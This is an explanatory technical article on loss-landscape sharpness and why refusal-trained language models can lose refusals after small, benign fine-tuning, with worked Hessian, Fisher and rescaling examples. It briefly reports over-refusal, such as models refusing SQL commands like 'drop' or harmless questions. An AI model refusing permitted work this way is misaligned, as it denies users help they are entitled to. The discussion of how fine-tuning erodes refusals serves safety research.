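# Why overfitted models are sensitive to small parameter updates

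## Loss, fine-tuning, overfitting and refusal

A language model that fits one narrow dataset almost perfectly can change its behaviour sharply when someone later trains it a little on something else. This matters for refusals, which developers teach chat models by training them on examples of declining dangerous requests. Other people then train the same models further, for instance to write in a house style or to answer questions about a product. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that such customization can weaken refusals even when the new training data are harmless.

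A model's sensitivity to small updates may not be visible before it is updated. Suppose two chat models give the same answers, including refusals, and a developer gives both the same small update on the same harmless examples. One model may behave as before, while the other starts answering requests it used to refuse. General ability can be lost in a similar way. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) took models that predicted ordinary text equally well and trained them to the same standard on a new task. Some lost more of their earlier ability than others.

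The usual explanation treats a model's error on a dataset as the height of a terrain, and the model's parameters as a position on it. The fragile model lies at the bottom of a narrow, steep-sided valley, and the sturdy model at the bottom of a wide one. Both points are equally low, so the two models perform equally well until their parameters change, when the same small change raises the fragile model's error more.

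### Weights, loss and gradient

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its weights, often billions of them. Given some text, it outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The loss is a number saying how badly the model predicts the answers in a given dataset. For language models it is normally the cross-entropy:

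$$L_D(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\;\sum_{t}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $D$ for a dataset of prompts $x$ and answers $y$, and $N$ for the number of answer tokens. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave each correct token, averaged over all answer tokens. A token with probability 0.99 has a loss of about 0.01, one with probability 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. An average loss near zero therefore means that the model puts nearly all its probability on the exact wording in the dataset.

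The gradient $\nabla L_D(\theta)$ is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Training computes the gradient on a small batch of examples and moves the weights the opposite way:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L_D(\theta)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of the step. Practical optimizers rescale the step for each weight, but they still use the gradient of the loss on the current batch. At a minimum of the loss the gradient is zero, so further training on the same data barely changes the weights.

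### Pretraining, fine-tuning and refusal training

Pretraining is the long first stage, when the model learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of text. Fine-tuning continues from the pretrained weights on a much smaller dataset, chosen to give the model a particular skill or style. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on prompts paired with example answers, using the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining.

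Full fine-tuning can change every weight. The main alternative is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it, so the model uses $W_0 + BA$. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, whereas LoRA with an inner dimension of 8 adjusts 65,536. $B$ starts at zero, so the model is initially identical to the pretrained one. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) calls LoRA the standard way to fine-tune large models.

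LoRA freezes the original weights $W_0$, but it still changes the model's position in parameter space because the model computes with the sum $W_0 + BA$, and training changes $BA$. LoRA restricts the directions in which this sum can move. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned with LoRA stay closer to their pretrained knowledge than fully fine-tuned ones and depend more heavily on the learning rate.

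In its simplest form, refusal training is supervised fine-tuning on a mixture of refusal data and normal data. The refusal data pairs mostly harmful prompts with answers that decline to help, and the normal data pairs harmless prompts with helpful answers. Refusals can be a small share of the mixture. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which a share of about 5% was often enough to produce safe answers to about 95% of toxic prompts.

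Not every developer still trains models this way. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI replaced the all-or-nothing choice between complying and refusing when it trained GPT-5. In the reinforcement-learning stage, where a model learns from scores on its own answers, OpenAI multiplied each answer's safety score by its helpfulness score, so a cautious partial answer could score well and an unhelpful refusal scored badly. The sharp-valley explanation is about the older kind of training, which fits a model to a fixed set of prompts and refusals.

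### One set of weights, many landscapes

A loss landscape is the loss on one dataset as a function of the model's weights. Each dataset therefore has its own landscape over the same weights. A model can be at a minimum of the landscape for refusal data while being on a slope of the landscape for normal data.

A toy model with a single weight $w$ illustrates this. Its loss is $(w-1)^2$ on refusal data and $(w-3)^2$ on normal data. At $w=1$, the refusal loss and its gradient are both zero, so more training on refusal data would not change $w$. The normal loss is 4 and its gradient is −4. One training step on normal data with a learning rate of 0.05 moves $w$ to 1.2. The refusal data has no influence on this step because the batch contains none. The normal loss falls to 3.24, and the refusal loss rises to 0.04.

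With billions of weights, there is more room for an update to be harmless, because a step that lowers the loss on a new task may follow a direction in which the loss on the old task is flat. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) builds a training method on this possibility. It points out that many different settings of the weights give the same performance, so there is likely to be a good solution for the new task close to the solution for the old one. Ordinary training may miss that solution, however, because it follows only the slope of the new task's loss, which may lead to weights that perform worse on the old task.

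Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, moved models' weights along random directions and tested language knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety at each distance. This gave several landscapes over the same weights, measured by the share of tasks failed rather than by cross-entropy. In the Llama and Qwen models, safety survived moves as large as basic language ability did, but in a Mistral model safety failed after much smaller moves. Calling a model "sharp" is therefore incomplete without saying on which dataset and which of several measures was used.

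### Overfitting, forgetting and overtraining

Google's *Overfitting*, an introductory page for developers, gives the standard definition that a model overfits when it matches its training set so closely that it fails to make correct predictions on new data. The usual way to detect this is to plot the loss on the training set and the loss on examples held out of training. When a model overfits, the training loss keeps falling while the held-out loss begins to rise.

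Fine-tuning is much more prone to overfitting than pretraining. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) attributes the difference to the general text in pretraining, which makes up most of each batch and keeps the model from memorizing the text from any one specialized field. In one comparison, a model that had seen the specialized data more than 33 times during pretraining, at 5% of the mixture, still overfitted less in later fine-tuning than a model seeing those data for the first time.

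When a chat model overfits to refusals, its training loss is close to zero and it gives the same rigid answer to dissimilar questions. *Attack via Overfitting* (2025) measures this sameness by the average similarity between a model's answers to different questions. In an extreme case, the model would refuse to explain how to boil an egg. Milder cases are called over-refusal. For example, *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) reports that "drop" and "execute", ordinary commands in the database language SQL, can trigger a refusal because they resemble words in harmful prompts.

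*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) offers a plausible account of why a narrow dataset would produce rigidity, though its models learned things like false facts about baking, not refusals. If every training example shares one theme, the model can lower its loss by representing that theme all the time, whatever the input. The researchers found such a constant shift in the models' internal activity. When they removed it, loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models they tested this way. Loss on ordinary web text fell in two of the three, so in those two the shift was helping on the narrow data and hurting performance elsewhere. In the third, a small Gemma model, the web text test could not separate the effect of removing the shift from general disruption. Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data weakened the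 shift considerably, even at one part in ten.

Near-zero training loss does not by itself make a model rigid. In *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained models on 2,000 short passages of fiction for 20 passes, until the training loss was almost zero. The loss on held-out text became much worse, as the textbook definition of overfitting predicts, but the models wrote better. Before this training, human judges rated 4.9% of the longer continuations by TinyLlama, the smallest model, at least as good as the original text. Afterwards, the figure was 34.3%. In *Beyond Temperature*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained the same model for 260 passes, and the share of distinct tokens in its output rose from 0.40 to 0.68, with far less repetition. A likely reason the models did not become rigid is that 2,000 stories have no single answer in common, whereas a set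 of refusals very nearly does. Low training loss alone is therefore weak evidence that a model will repeat one answer everywhere, because the similarity of the training answers also matters.

A model forgets when later training on something else makes it lose an earlier ability or behaviour. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) describes forgetting as fine-tuning that lowers the loss on its own dataset but greatly raises the loss on another. A refusal-trained model that stops refusing after fine-tuning on harmless data has forgotten in this sense, whether or not it was overfitted beforehand.

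*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) uses "catastrophic overtraining" to mean that pretraining beyond some number of tokens makes a model worse after later modification. An overtrained model need not be overfitted, because its predictions on new text were still improving when pretraining ended and the damage appears only after fine-tuning. Experiments on overtraining are relevant to the sharp-valley explanation because they also involve sensitivity to small updates, but they provide little evidence about what happens when a model memorizes a few hundred refusals.

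### The explanation as four premises

*Attack via Overfitting* applies the sharp-valley account to refusals, arguing that a model overfitted on refusal data ends in a narrow minimum, where small changes to the weights greatly change the loss. The explanation for why such a model stops refusing depends on four premises and fails if any of them is false.

1. Tight fitting makes a minimum sharp. Low loss does not establish this, because the bottom of a wide valley can be exactly as low as the bottom of a narrow one. The premise is that pressing the loss on a narrow dataset towards zero also makes the sides of the valley steeper.

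2. In a sharp minimum, a small weight change raises the loss a lot. This is close to a matter of definition. If the refusal loss in the toy model were $100(w-1)^2$, the same step from 1 to 1.2 would raise it by 4 instead of 0.04. What remains open is how far the approximation holds, since a real fine-tuning run may carry the weights beyond the region in which the measured steepness applies.

3. Unrelated data move the weights in the steep directions. A valley in billions of dimensions can be steep in a few of them and nearly flat in the rest. A model that declines harmless questions has a high loss on normal data, so there is plenty of slope to push it somewhere. But the push has to have a substantial component along the directions in which the refusal loss climbs, and nothing about a sharp minimum guarantees that.

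4. A raised loss shows as changed behaviour. Suppose the probability of a refusal's opening word drops from 0.99 to 0.6. The loss on that word rises from 0.01 to 0.51, about fiftyfold, and yet refusing is still the likeliest way for the answer to begin. If the model always picks its likeliest token, a user would see no difference. The loss has to rise on the tokens that decide between declining and complying, and by enough to put a different one on top.

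## What sharpness means and how it is calculated

Researchers measure sharpness in several ways, though the sharp-valley explanation treats it as a single property. The choice of measure can change which of two models counts as sharper. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) describes three definitions of flatness that researchers were using: the size of the low-loss region around a minimum, the curvature at its bottom, and the highest loss within a fixed distance of it. Most current measures derive from the curvature.

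### The Hessian and directional curvature

In a model with one weight, the steepness of a valley is the second derivative of the loss. It is 2 for the toy refusal loss $(w-1)^2$ and 200 for the steeper version, $100(w-1)^2$. With many weights, the second derivatives form a matrix, the Hessian $H = \nabla^2 L_D(\theta)$. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which the slope for weight $i$ changes as weight $j$ moves. For a small change $\Delta$ in the weights,

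$$L_D(\theta+\Delta) \approx L_D(\theta) + \nabla L_D(\theta)^\top \Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top H \Delta$$

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so only the last term raises the loss. Directional curvature is the part of that term that depends on the direction $u$ of the change and not on its length:

$$\kappa(u; H) = \frac{u^\top H u}{\|u\|^2}$$

A model with two weights and the loss $50w_1^2 + 0.5w_2^2$ has a curvature of 100 along $w_1$, 1 along $w_2$, and 50.5 along the diagonal between them. Moving the weights a distance of 0.1 from the minimum in these directions raises the loss by 0.5, 0.005, and about 0.25, respectively.

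Watts and colleagues compute this quantity with $u$ set to the actual change that fine-tuning made to the weights. Of all the measures, this is the most relevant to forgetting because it measures how steep the old loss is in the direction the model moved. The drawback is that it can only be computed after fine-tuning. The result also applies only to that model and fine-tuning run, since another dataset or optimizer would move the weights differently.

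The Hessian of a model with a billion weights has $10^{18}$ entries, far too many to store. Fortunately, the formulas need only the product of $H$ with a vector, which is the change in the gradient when the weights move slightly along that vector:

$$Hu \approx \frac{\nabla L_D(\theta + \epsilon u) - \nabla L_D(\theta)}{\epsilon}$$

Automatic differentiation software can compute the product exactly with as much computation as a few gradients take. Calculating the directional curvature requires only one such product.

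### The top eigenvalue

Without a particular update in mind, one can ask for the curvature in the worst direction. This is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian:

$$\lambda_{\max}(H) = \max_{\|v\|=1} v^\top H v$$

An eigenvector is a direction that multiplication by $H$ stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the amount of stretching. Power iteration uses this to find the largest one:

1. Draw a random vector $v$ and scale it to length 1.
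2. Compute $Hv$.
3. Take $v^\top Hv$ as the current estimate of the eigenvalue.
4. Divide $Hv$ by its length, use the result as the new $v$, and go back to step 2 until the estimate stops changing.

The random starting vector is a mixture of all the eigenvectors. Each multiplication stretches the component with the largest eigenvalue most, so that component gradually dominates the vector. In the two-weight example, starting from the diagonal gives an estimate of 50.5, and one multiplication improves it to 99.99. Convergence is slower when the two largest eigenvalues are close. If they were 100 and 90, each multiplication would shrink the second component by only a tenth relative to the first. Away from a minimum, the method can also converge to a large negative eigenvalue, because it finds the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value.

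Each round of power iteration requires one Hessian-vector product over the whole dataset, and a large model may need dozens of rounds. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses Lanczos iteration, a faster related method that combines the vectors from all the rounds. Rofin and colleagues consider computing the eigenvalue infeasible for large language models.

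*Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* describes the top eigenvalue as the definition of sharpness most relevant to training dynamics. A short calculation on a quadratic loss shows why. A gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the minimum along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ by $1-\eta\lambda$. If $\lambda$ exceeds $2/\eta$, each step overshoots and ends farther from the minimum along that direction. In the two-weight example, any learning rate above 0.02 makes $w_1$ diverge, however flat the loss is along $w_2$.

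### The trace

The trace of the Hessian is the sum of its diagonal entries, which equals the sum of its eigenvalues. Divided by the number of weights, it gives the average curvature over all directions. Hutchinson's estimator finds it without computing the diagonal:

1. Draw a vector $z$ whose entries are +1 or −1, each with probability one half.
2. Compute $Hz$.
3. Compute $z^\top Hz$.
4. Repeat with new vectors and average the results.

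The method works because $z^\top Hz$ adds up every entry $H_{ij}$ multiplied by $z_iz_j$. The diagonal entries add up to the trace because $z_i^2$ is always 1. For the off-diagonal entries, $z_iz_j$ is equally likely to be 1 or −1, so their contributions average to zero. For the matrix with 2 and 3 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere, the vector (1, 1) gives 7 and the vector (1, −1) gives 3, which average to 5, the trace. Each draw requires one Hessian-vector product, and the number of draws needed depends on how much the results vary.

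Trace and top eigenvalue can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose two models each have a thousand weights. The first has a curvature of 100 in one direction and zero in all the others, so its top eigenvalue and trace are both 100. The second has a curvature of 1 in every direction, so its top eigenvalue is 1 and its trace is 1,000. An update along the first model's one curved direction would do far more damage than any update of the same length could do to the second model, but a random update would do more damage to the second. Real networks are more like the first model. *Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) cites several studies in which a large share of the Hessian's eigenvalues were zero or close to it.

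### Random noise

A cheaper approach is to add random noise to the weights and see what happens. If every weight receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average rise in loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[L_D(\theta+\epsilon) - L_D(\theta)\big] \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$$

The gradient term averages to zero because the noise is as likely to point uphill as downhill, and the curvature term averages to half the trace times $\sigma^2$. For small noise, the average rise in loss therefore gives another way to estimate the trace, using only evaluations of the loss and no gradients. With larger noise the formula no longer holds, but the average rise is still meaningful because it is measured at that distance rather than extrapolated from the curvature at the minimum.

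Sharpness can also be measured by the worst case, which is the highest loss within a fixed distance of the current weights. For small distances, this measure depends on the top eigenvalue, just as the average rise depends on the trace. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a training method that seeks flatter minima, minimizes an approximation of this worst-case loss.

Rofin and colleagues measure the change in a model's predictions instead of the change in its loss:

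$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;\epsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\theta+\epsilon}(\cdot\mid x),\; p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p,q) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$ is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Here it compares the next-token probabilities with and without noise, so calculating it requires text but no correct answers. The researchers used a noise level of 0.00001, a sample of 4,000 items from the Pile (a public collection of text), and ten random draws of noise for each batch.

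To check the estimate, they computed the true top eigenvalue for Pythia-14m, a language model with 14 million parameters, at successive points in its pretraining. The estimate followed the true value closely. This is good evidence that the estimate can track one small model over time, but weaker evidence that it can compare different models with billions of parameters. The noise-based estimate averages over directions, while the top eigenvalue measures the worst one, so the two may not always agree.

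One of their own experiments also went against expectation. They continued the pretraining of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, for 2,000 steps, once with a constant learning rate and once lowering it to zero over the second half. In finished pretraining runs, the estimate had risen when the learning rate fell. This time it followed a similar curve in both runs and, if anything, declined slightly. The researchers suspect that the run was too short or that a change in the training data disturbed it. The experiment cannot show whether the estimate missed the expected rise in sharpness or the rise did not happen.

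### The Fisher matrix and the empirical Fisher

The Fisher matrix connects changes in a model's weights with changes in its output probabilities:

$$F(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_n)}\Big[\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x_n)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x_n)^\top\Big]$$

For each prompt $x_n$, one samples an answer $y$ from the model, computes the gradient of the answer's log-probability, and multiplies the gradient by its transpose to form a matrix. The average of these matrices is the Fisher matrix $F$. A small weight change $\Delta$ produces an average KL divergence of about $\frac{1}{2}\Delta^\top F\Delta$, so Rofin and colleagues' noise estimate is roughly $\frac{\sigma^2}{2}$ times the trace of $F$.

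The Fisher matrix is also an approximation to the Hessian. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) shows that for losses such as cross-entropy, the gap between the two shrinks as the model fits the data better, and disappears at a perfect fit. The two should therefore be close on refusal data that a model has nearly memorized, but they may differ considerably on normal data that it predicts badly.

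Many researchers use a shortcut, the empirical Fisher, which replaces the sampled answer with the fixed target answer $y_n$ from the dataset:

$$\tilde F(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \nabla\log p_\theta(y_n\mid x_n)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y_n\mid x_n)^\top$$

The empirical Fisher can differ greatly from the Fisher matrix. Consider a model with a single weight $w$ that refuses with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-w})$, on a dataset where the target answer is always a refusal. The true curvature of the loss and the Fisher matrix, here a single number, both equal $p(1-p)$, while the empirical Fisher is $(1-p)^2$.

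| Probability of the target answer | Loss | True curvature and Fisher | Empirical Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.0099 | 0.98 |

The true curvature is the same in the top and bottom rows, but the empirical Fisher differs by a factor of almost ten thousand. It is large in the bottom row only because the model assigns the target answer a low probability, which produces a large gradient. In the top row, it is about 99 times smaller than the true curvature. The true curvature is also small in that row, so a nearly perfect fit does not necessarily mean a sharp minimum.

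This matters when comparing refusal data with normal data. A model that refuses everything gives helpful answers a very low probability, so its empirical Fisher on normal data would be large even if the loss there were nearly flat. A difference in empirical Fisher between the two datasets could therefore reflect how well the model fits each one rather than how sharp the loss is.

The empirical and true Fisher are often confused. Kunstner and colleagues note that some authors call the empirical version "the Fisher", and that other programmers have used it when reimplementing the method that Kirkpatrick and colleagues designed to prevent forgetting. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) had already warned that the empirical version was considerably less useful than the true Fisher as a measure of curvature. Chopra, Halbe and colleagues (2026) still use squared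 gradients in *The Geometry of Robustness* to estimate which layers of an image-and-text model have the highest curvature. Saving computation is a poor reason to use squared gradients because, as Kunstner and colleagues point out, sampling one answer per prompt from the model gives an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher for the same amount of computation.

### The rescaling objection

In 2017, Dinh and colleagues objected that most of these measures can change even when the network's outputs stay the same. They studied networks of rectified units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying all the weights in one layer of such a network by 10 and dividing those in the next layer by 10 changes the Hessian but none of the outputs. They proved that a suitable rescaling can make the Hessian's top eigenvalue arbitrarily large.

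Two weights are enough to see this. Let a model multiply its input by $w_1w_2$, and let its loss be $(w_1w_2-1)^2$. The loss is zero wherever the product is 1, and at those points the Hessian is

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 2w_2^2 & 2 \\ 2 & 2w_1^2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The Hessian's eigenvalues are $2(w_1^2+w_2^2)$ and 0. The top eigenvalue is 4 at the point (1, 1) and 200.02 at (10, 0.1). Both points define the same function, but the second is about fifty times as sharp because the loss there is more sensitive to changes in the weights. Adding 0.1 to $w_2$ raises the loss to 0.01 at the first point and to 1 at the second.

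The same rescaling is possible in LoRA, where multiplying $B$ by 10 and dividing $A$ by 10 leaves the product $BA$ unchanged. *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) finds a similar effect in networks without rectified units, where sharpness can be arbitrarily high if one weight matrix is small enough.

Dinh and colleagues were arguing against the claim that flat minima generalize better, meaning that they perform better on new data. Their objection is decisive against that claim, because two models that compute the same function must generalize equally well. It has less force against claims about the effects of further training. *Flatness is a False Friend* points out that rescaling also changes the gradient, so the same training step can affect two models differently even when they compute the same function.

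Suppose a new task has the loss $(w_1w_2-2)^2$, which is lowest when the product $w_1w_2$ is 2, and the learning rate is 0.001. One step from (1, 1) moves the product to 1.004 and raises the old loss to 0.000016. One step from (10, 0.1) moves the product to 1.2 and raises the old loss to 0.04. The second model looks sharper and does forget more in that step, but it also learns more of the new task. If both models train until the product reaches 1.2, both have an old loss of 0.04. Researchers who compare forgetting therefore need to report whether the models took the same number of steps or learned the new task equally well.

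### Adaptive measures

The usual reply to the rescaling objection is to measure weight changes relative to the size of the weights. Cheng and colleagues use the adaptive Hessian,

$$H_{\mathrm{adaptive}} = \mathrm{diag}(|w|)\;\nabla^2 L_D(w)\;\mathrm{diag}(|w|)$$

where $\mathrm{diag}(|w|)$ is a matrix with the absolute values of the weights on its diagonal. In the two-weight example, every entry of the adaptive Hessian is 2 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), so the top eigenvalue is 4 at both points. The trace, the top eigenvalue and the noise test all have adaptive versions. For the noise test, each weight receives noise in proportion to its own size.

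*Minimum sharpness* (2021) takes another route and defines sharpness as the smallest Hessian trace that any rescaling of the layers can achieve. For a network with $D$ layers, this has a simple formula:

$$D\left(\prod_{d=1}^{D} \mathrm{tr}(H_d)\right)^{1/D}$$

Here $H_d$ is the part of the Hessian for layer $d$. In the two-weight example, the formula gives 4 at every minimum, the same value as the ordinary trace at the balanced point (1, 1).

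Neither solution is complete. Cheng and colleagues note that rescaling is only one way that different weights can produce the same function. An adaptive measure also leaves out any weight that is exactly zero, even though fine-tuning can change it. LoRA, for example, starts with all of $B$ at zero. The KL measure that Rofin and colleagues use is not adaptive. It adds the same amount of noise to every weight, so a model could appear sharper only because its weights are smaller.

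### Two-dimensional slices

The pictures of valleys and ridges in many papers are two-dimensional slices through the loss landscape. To make one, a researcher starts from the trained weights $\theta^*$ and draws two random directions, $\delta$ and $\eta$, each with as many entries as the model has weights. The next step is to scale both directions to the weights. The researcher then computes

$$f(\alpha,\beta) = L_D(\theta^* + \alpha\delta + \beta\eta)$$

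for a grid of values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and plots the results as a surface or contour map. A grid of 51 by 51 points requires 2,601 evaluations of the loss.

The scaling step comes from Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*. They divide each direction into filters, the groups of weights that feed a single unit, and give each group the same length as the corresponding group in the model:

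$$\delta_g^{\text{scaled}} = \frac{\|\theta^*_g\|}{\|\delta_g\|}\;\delta_g$$

Here $\delta_g$ and $\theta^*_g$ are the parts of the random direction and of the trained weights that belong to filter $g$. They showed why this scaling is necessary by training an image classifier with batches of 128 and of 8,192 examples and plotting the loss along the line between the two solutions. The large-batch solution looked sharper than the small-batch one. When they added weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, the large-batch solution looked flatter, but the small-batch models performed better on test images in both cases. The plots had mostly reflected the size of the weights. With scaled directions, the differences between the models were much smaller, and the sharper-looking models had higher test error.

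Even a well-scaled slice can miss the directions that matter. In a model with a billion weights, a random direction has almost no component along any particular direction. If one direction had a curvature of 1,000 and all the others were flat, the curvature along a typical random direction would be about one millionth, and the plot would look flat. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) notes that random directions are very likely to be at right angles to the path that training takes. The plot also depends on which random directions the researcher draws, which *Roughness Index for Loss Landscapes of Neural Network Models* (2021) calls a significant limitation.

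*FuNNscope* (2022) defends random slices by citing a check in which regions that looked bowl-shaped had only very small negative eigenvalues, so the plots had not missed any large downward curves. This supports using random slices to judge whether the surroundings of a minimum are bowl-shaped, but it does not show that they reveal steep directions when there are only a few. A plot along the actual fine-tuning update is more informative for questions about forgetting.

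### How well sharpness predicts generalization

Cheng and colleagues tested adaptive sharpness measures on image classifiers. For each combination of network, dataset and optimizer, they trained at least 48 models with different settings and kept those with a training loss of 0.01 or less. They then compared the models in pairs and counted how often the less sharp model had the larger generalization gap, the difference between test loss and training loss. If a measure were unrelated to the gap, this would happen in about half the pairs.

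They compared the adaptive trace, which describes the bottom of the valley, with the average loss rise under large noise, whose standard deviation was half the size of each weight. The percentages give the share of pairs that each measure ranked wrongly:

| Network and dataset | Adaptive trace | Loss rise under large noise |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 55.4% | 13.3% |
| VGG13, CIFAR-10 | 63.3% | 21.2% |
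| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 46.0% | 5.8% |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | 84.8% | 26.6% |
| WideResNet without batch normalization, CIFAR-100 | 58.1% | 46.3% |

In these settings, curvature at the minimum was at best slightly more accurate than chance, and for the vision transformer it was usually wrong. The large-noise measure did much better, except on the WideResNet without batch normalization (a step that standardizes the outputs of each layer). Replacing the trace with the top eigenvalue usually made much less difference than changing the size of the perturbation.

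When the researchers also measured the overall size of the network's outputs, and counted only pairs where this measure and large-noise sharpness favoured the same model, the error rate fell further, to 1.5% for ResNet18 and 2.8% for VGG13. It was still 31.3% for the WideResNet without batch normalization.

These results come from testing unchanged image classifiers on new images. Forgetting is a drop in performance on old data after the model changes, and a steep loss can cause that directly, so a measure that predicts generalization badly might still predict forgetting well. Perturbation size matters in both cases, however, because fine-tuning also moves the weights a finite distance, and the curvature at the starting point may not describe the loss that far away.

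## How sharpness turns a small update into a large change

The main link between sharpness measures and forgetting is the second-order formula from the previous section, which estimates how much an update raises the old loss.

### The second-order estimate

Let $\theta$ be the weights before fine-tuning, $\Delta$ the total change that fine-tuning makes, and $L$ the loss on the old data, such as refusal data. Draw a straight line from $\theta$ to $\theta+\Delta$. Along this line the old loss starts with slope $\nabla L(\theta)^\top\Delta$, and its second derivative at a fraction $t$ of the way is $\Delta^\top H(\theta+t\Delta)\,\Delta$. Taylor's theorem then gives the exact rise:

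$$L(\theta+\Delta)-L(\theta) = \nabla L(\theta)^\top\Delta + \int_0^1 (1-t)\,\Delta^\top H(\theta+t\Delta)\,\Delta\;dt$$

Training does not follow the straight line, but this makes no difference, because the final loss depends only on where the weights end up.

To use the exact formula, one would need the Hessian at every point on the line. The second-order estimate uses the Hessian at the starting point throughout. Since $1-t$ integrates to one half, the integral becomes $\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top H\Delta$, as in the previous section. At a minimum of the old loss the gradient term vanishes, which leaves half the squared length of the step times the directional curvature along it:

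$$L(\theta+\Delta)-L(\theta) \approx \tfrac12\,\|\Delta\|^2\,\kappa(\Delta;H)$$

The estimate is too high if the curvature falls on the way to the new weights, and too low if it rises.

*Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020) uses this estimate to bound forgetting between two tasks. No direction has a higher curvature than the top eigenvalue, so the rise in loss cannot exceed $\frac12\lambda_{\max}\|\Delta\|^2$ as long as the estimate holds. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) applies it to the pretraining loss of language models, summing the contributions from each layer.

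Both papers treat the starting point as a minimum. Watts and colleagues justify this for pretrained models by noting that long pretraining makes the gradient small. However, the gradient term grows with the length of the step and the curvature term with its square, so even when the gradient is small, its term is the larger of the two for a short enough step. *Local vs Global continual learning* (Lanzillotta, Singh and colleagues, 2024) keeps the gradient term in its general formula. With that term included, an update can also lower the old loss, which is impossible at a minimum.

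### An example with two weights

The two-weight loss from the previous section is $(100x^2+y^2)/2$, with its minimum at $x=y=0$. This loss is quadratic, so the estimate is exact.

| Step $(x, y)$ | Squared length | Curvature along the step | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.01 | 100 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0.1) | 0.01 | 1 | 0.005 |
| (0.2, 0) | 0.04 | 100 | 2 |
| (0, 0.2) | 0.04 | 1 | 0.02 |
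| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Doubling the length of a step quadruples the increase in loss. A step along the flat direction has to be ten times as long as one along the steep direction to raise the loss by the same amount.

A step almost entirely along the flat direction can raise the loss much more than one exactly along it. The step (0.01, 0.0995) has the same length as (0, 0.1) and points nearly the same way, with only 1% of its squared length along $x$, but it raises the loss by 0.00995, about twice as much.

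If training stops short of the minimum, at $x=0.01$, the gradient along $x$ is 1. Moving another 0.1 away from the minimum raises the loss by 0.6, with 0.1 from the gradient and 0.5 from the curvature. For a step of 0.001, the gradient contributes 0.001 and the curvature only 0.00005.

Lanzillotta and colleagues conclude from the formula that the new task causes no forgetting as long as $\Delta^\top H\Delta = 0$, meaning that the update stays in directions where the old loss is flat. This assumes that the old task is at a minimum and the estimate is accurate. A flatter minimum has more such directions. They also point out that training for flat minima protects old tasks only if the weights stay close to the old solution.

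### Three reasons for a large change

A model can be sensitive to an update for three separate reasons:

- **Movement:** the new data move the weights a long way.
- **Cost:** a move of a given length raises the old loss a lot.
- **Response:** a given rise in the old loss changes the behaviour a lot.

Sharpness describes only how steeply the loss rises as the weights move away from a minimum. A model at a flat minimum can still lose a behaviour if training on new data moves its weights far enough.

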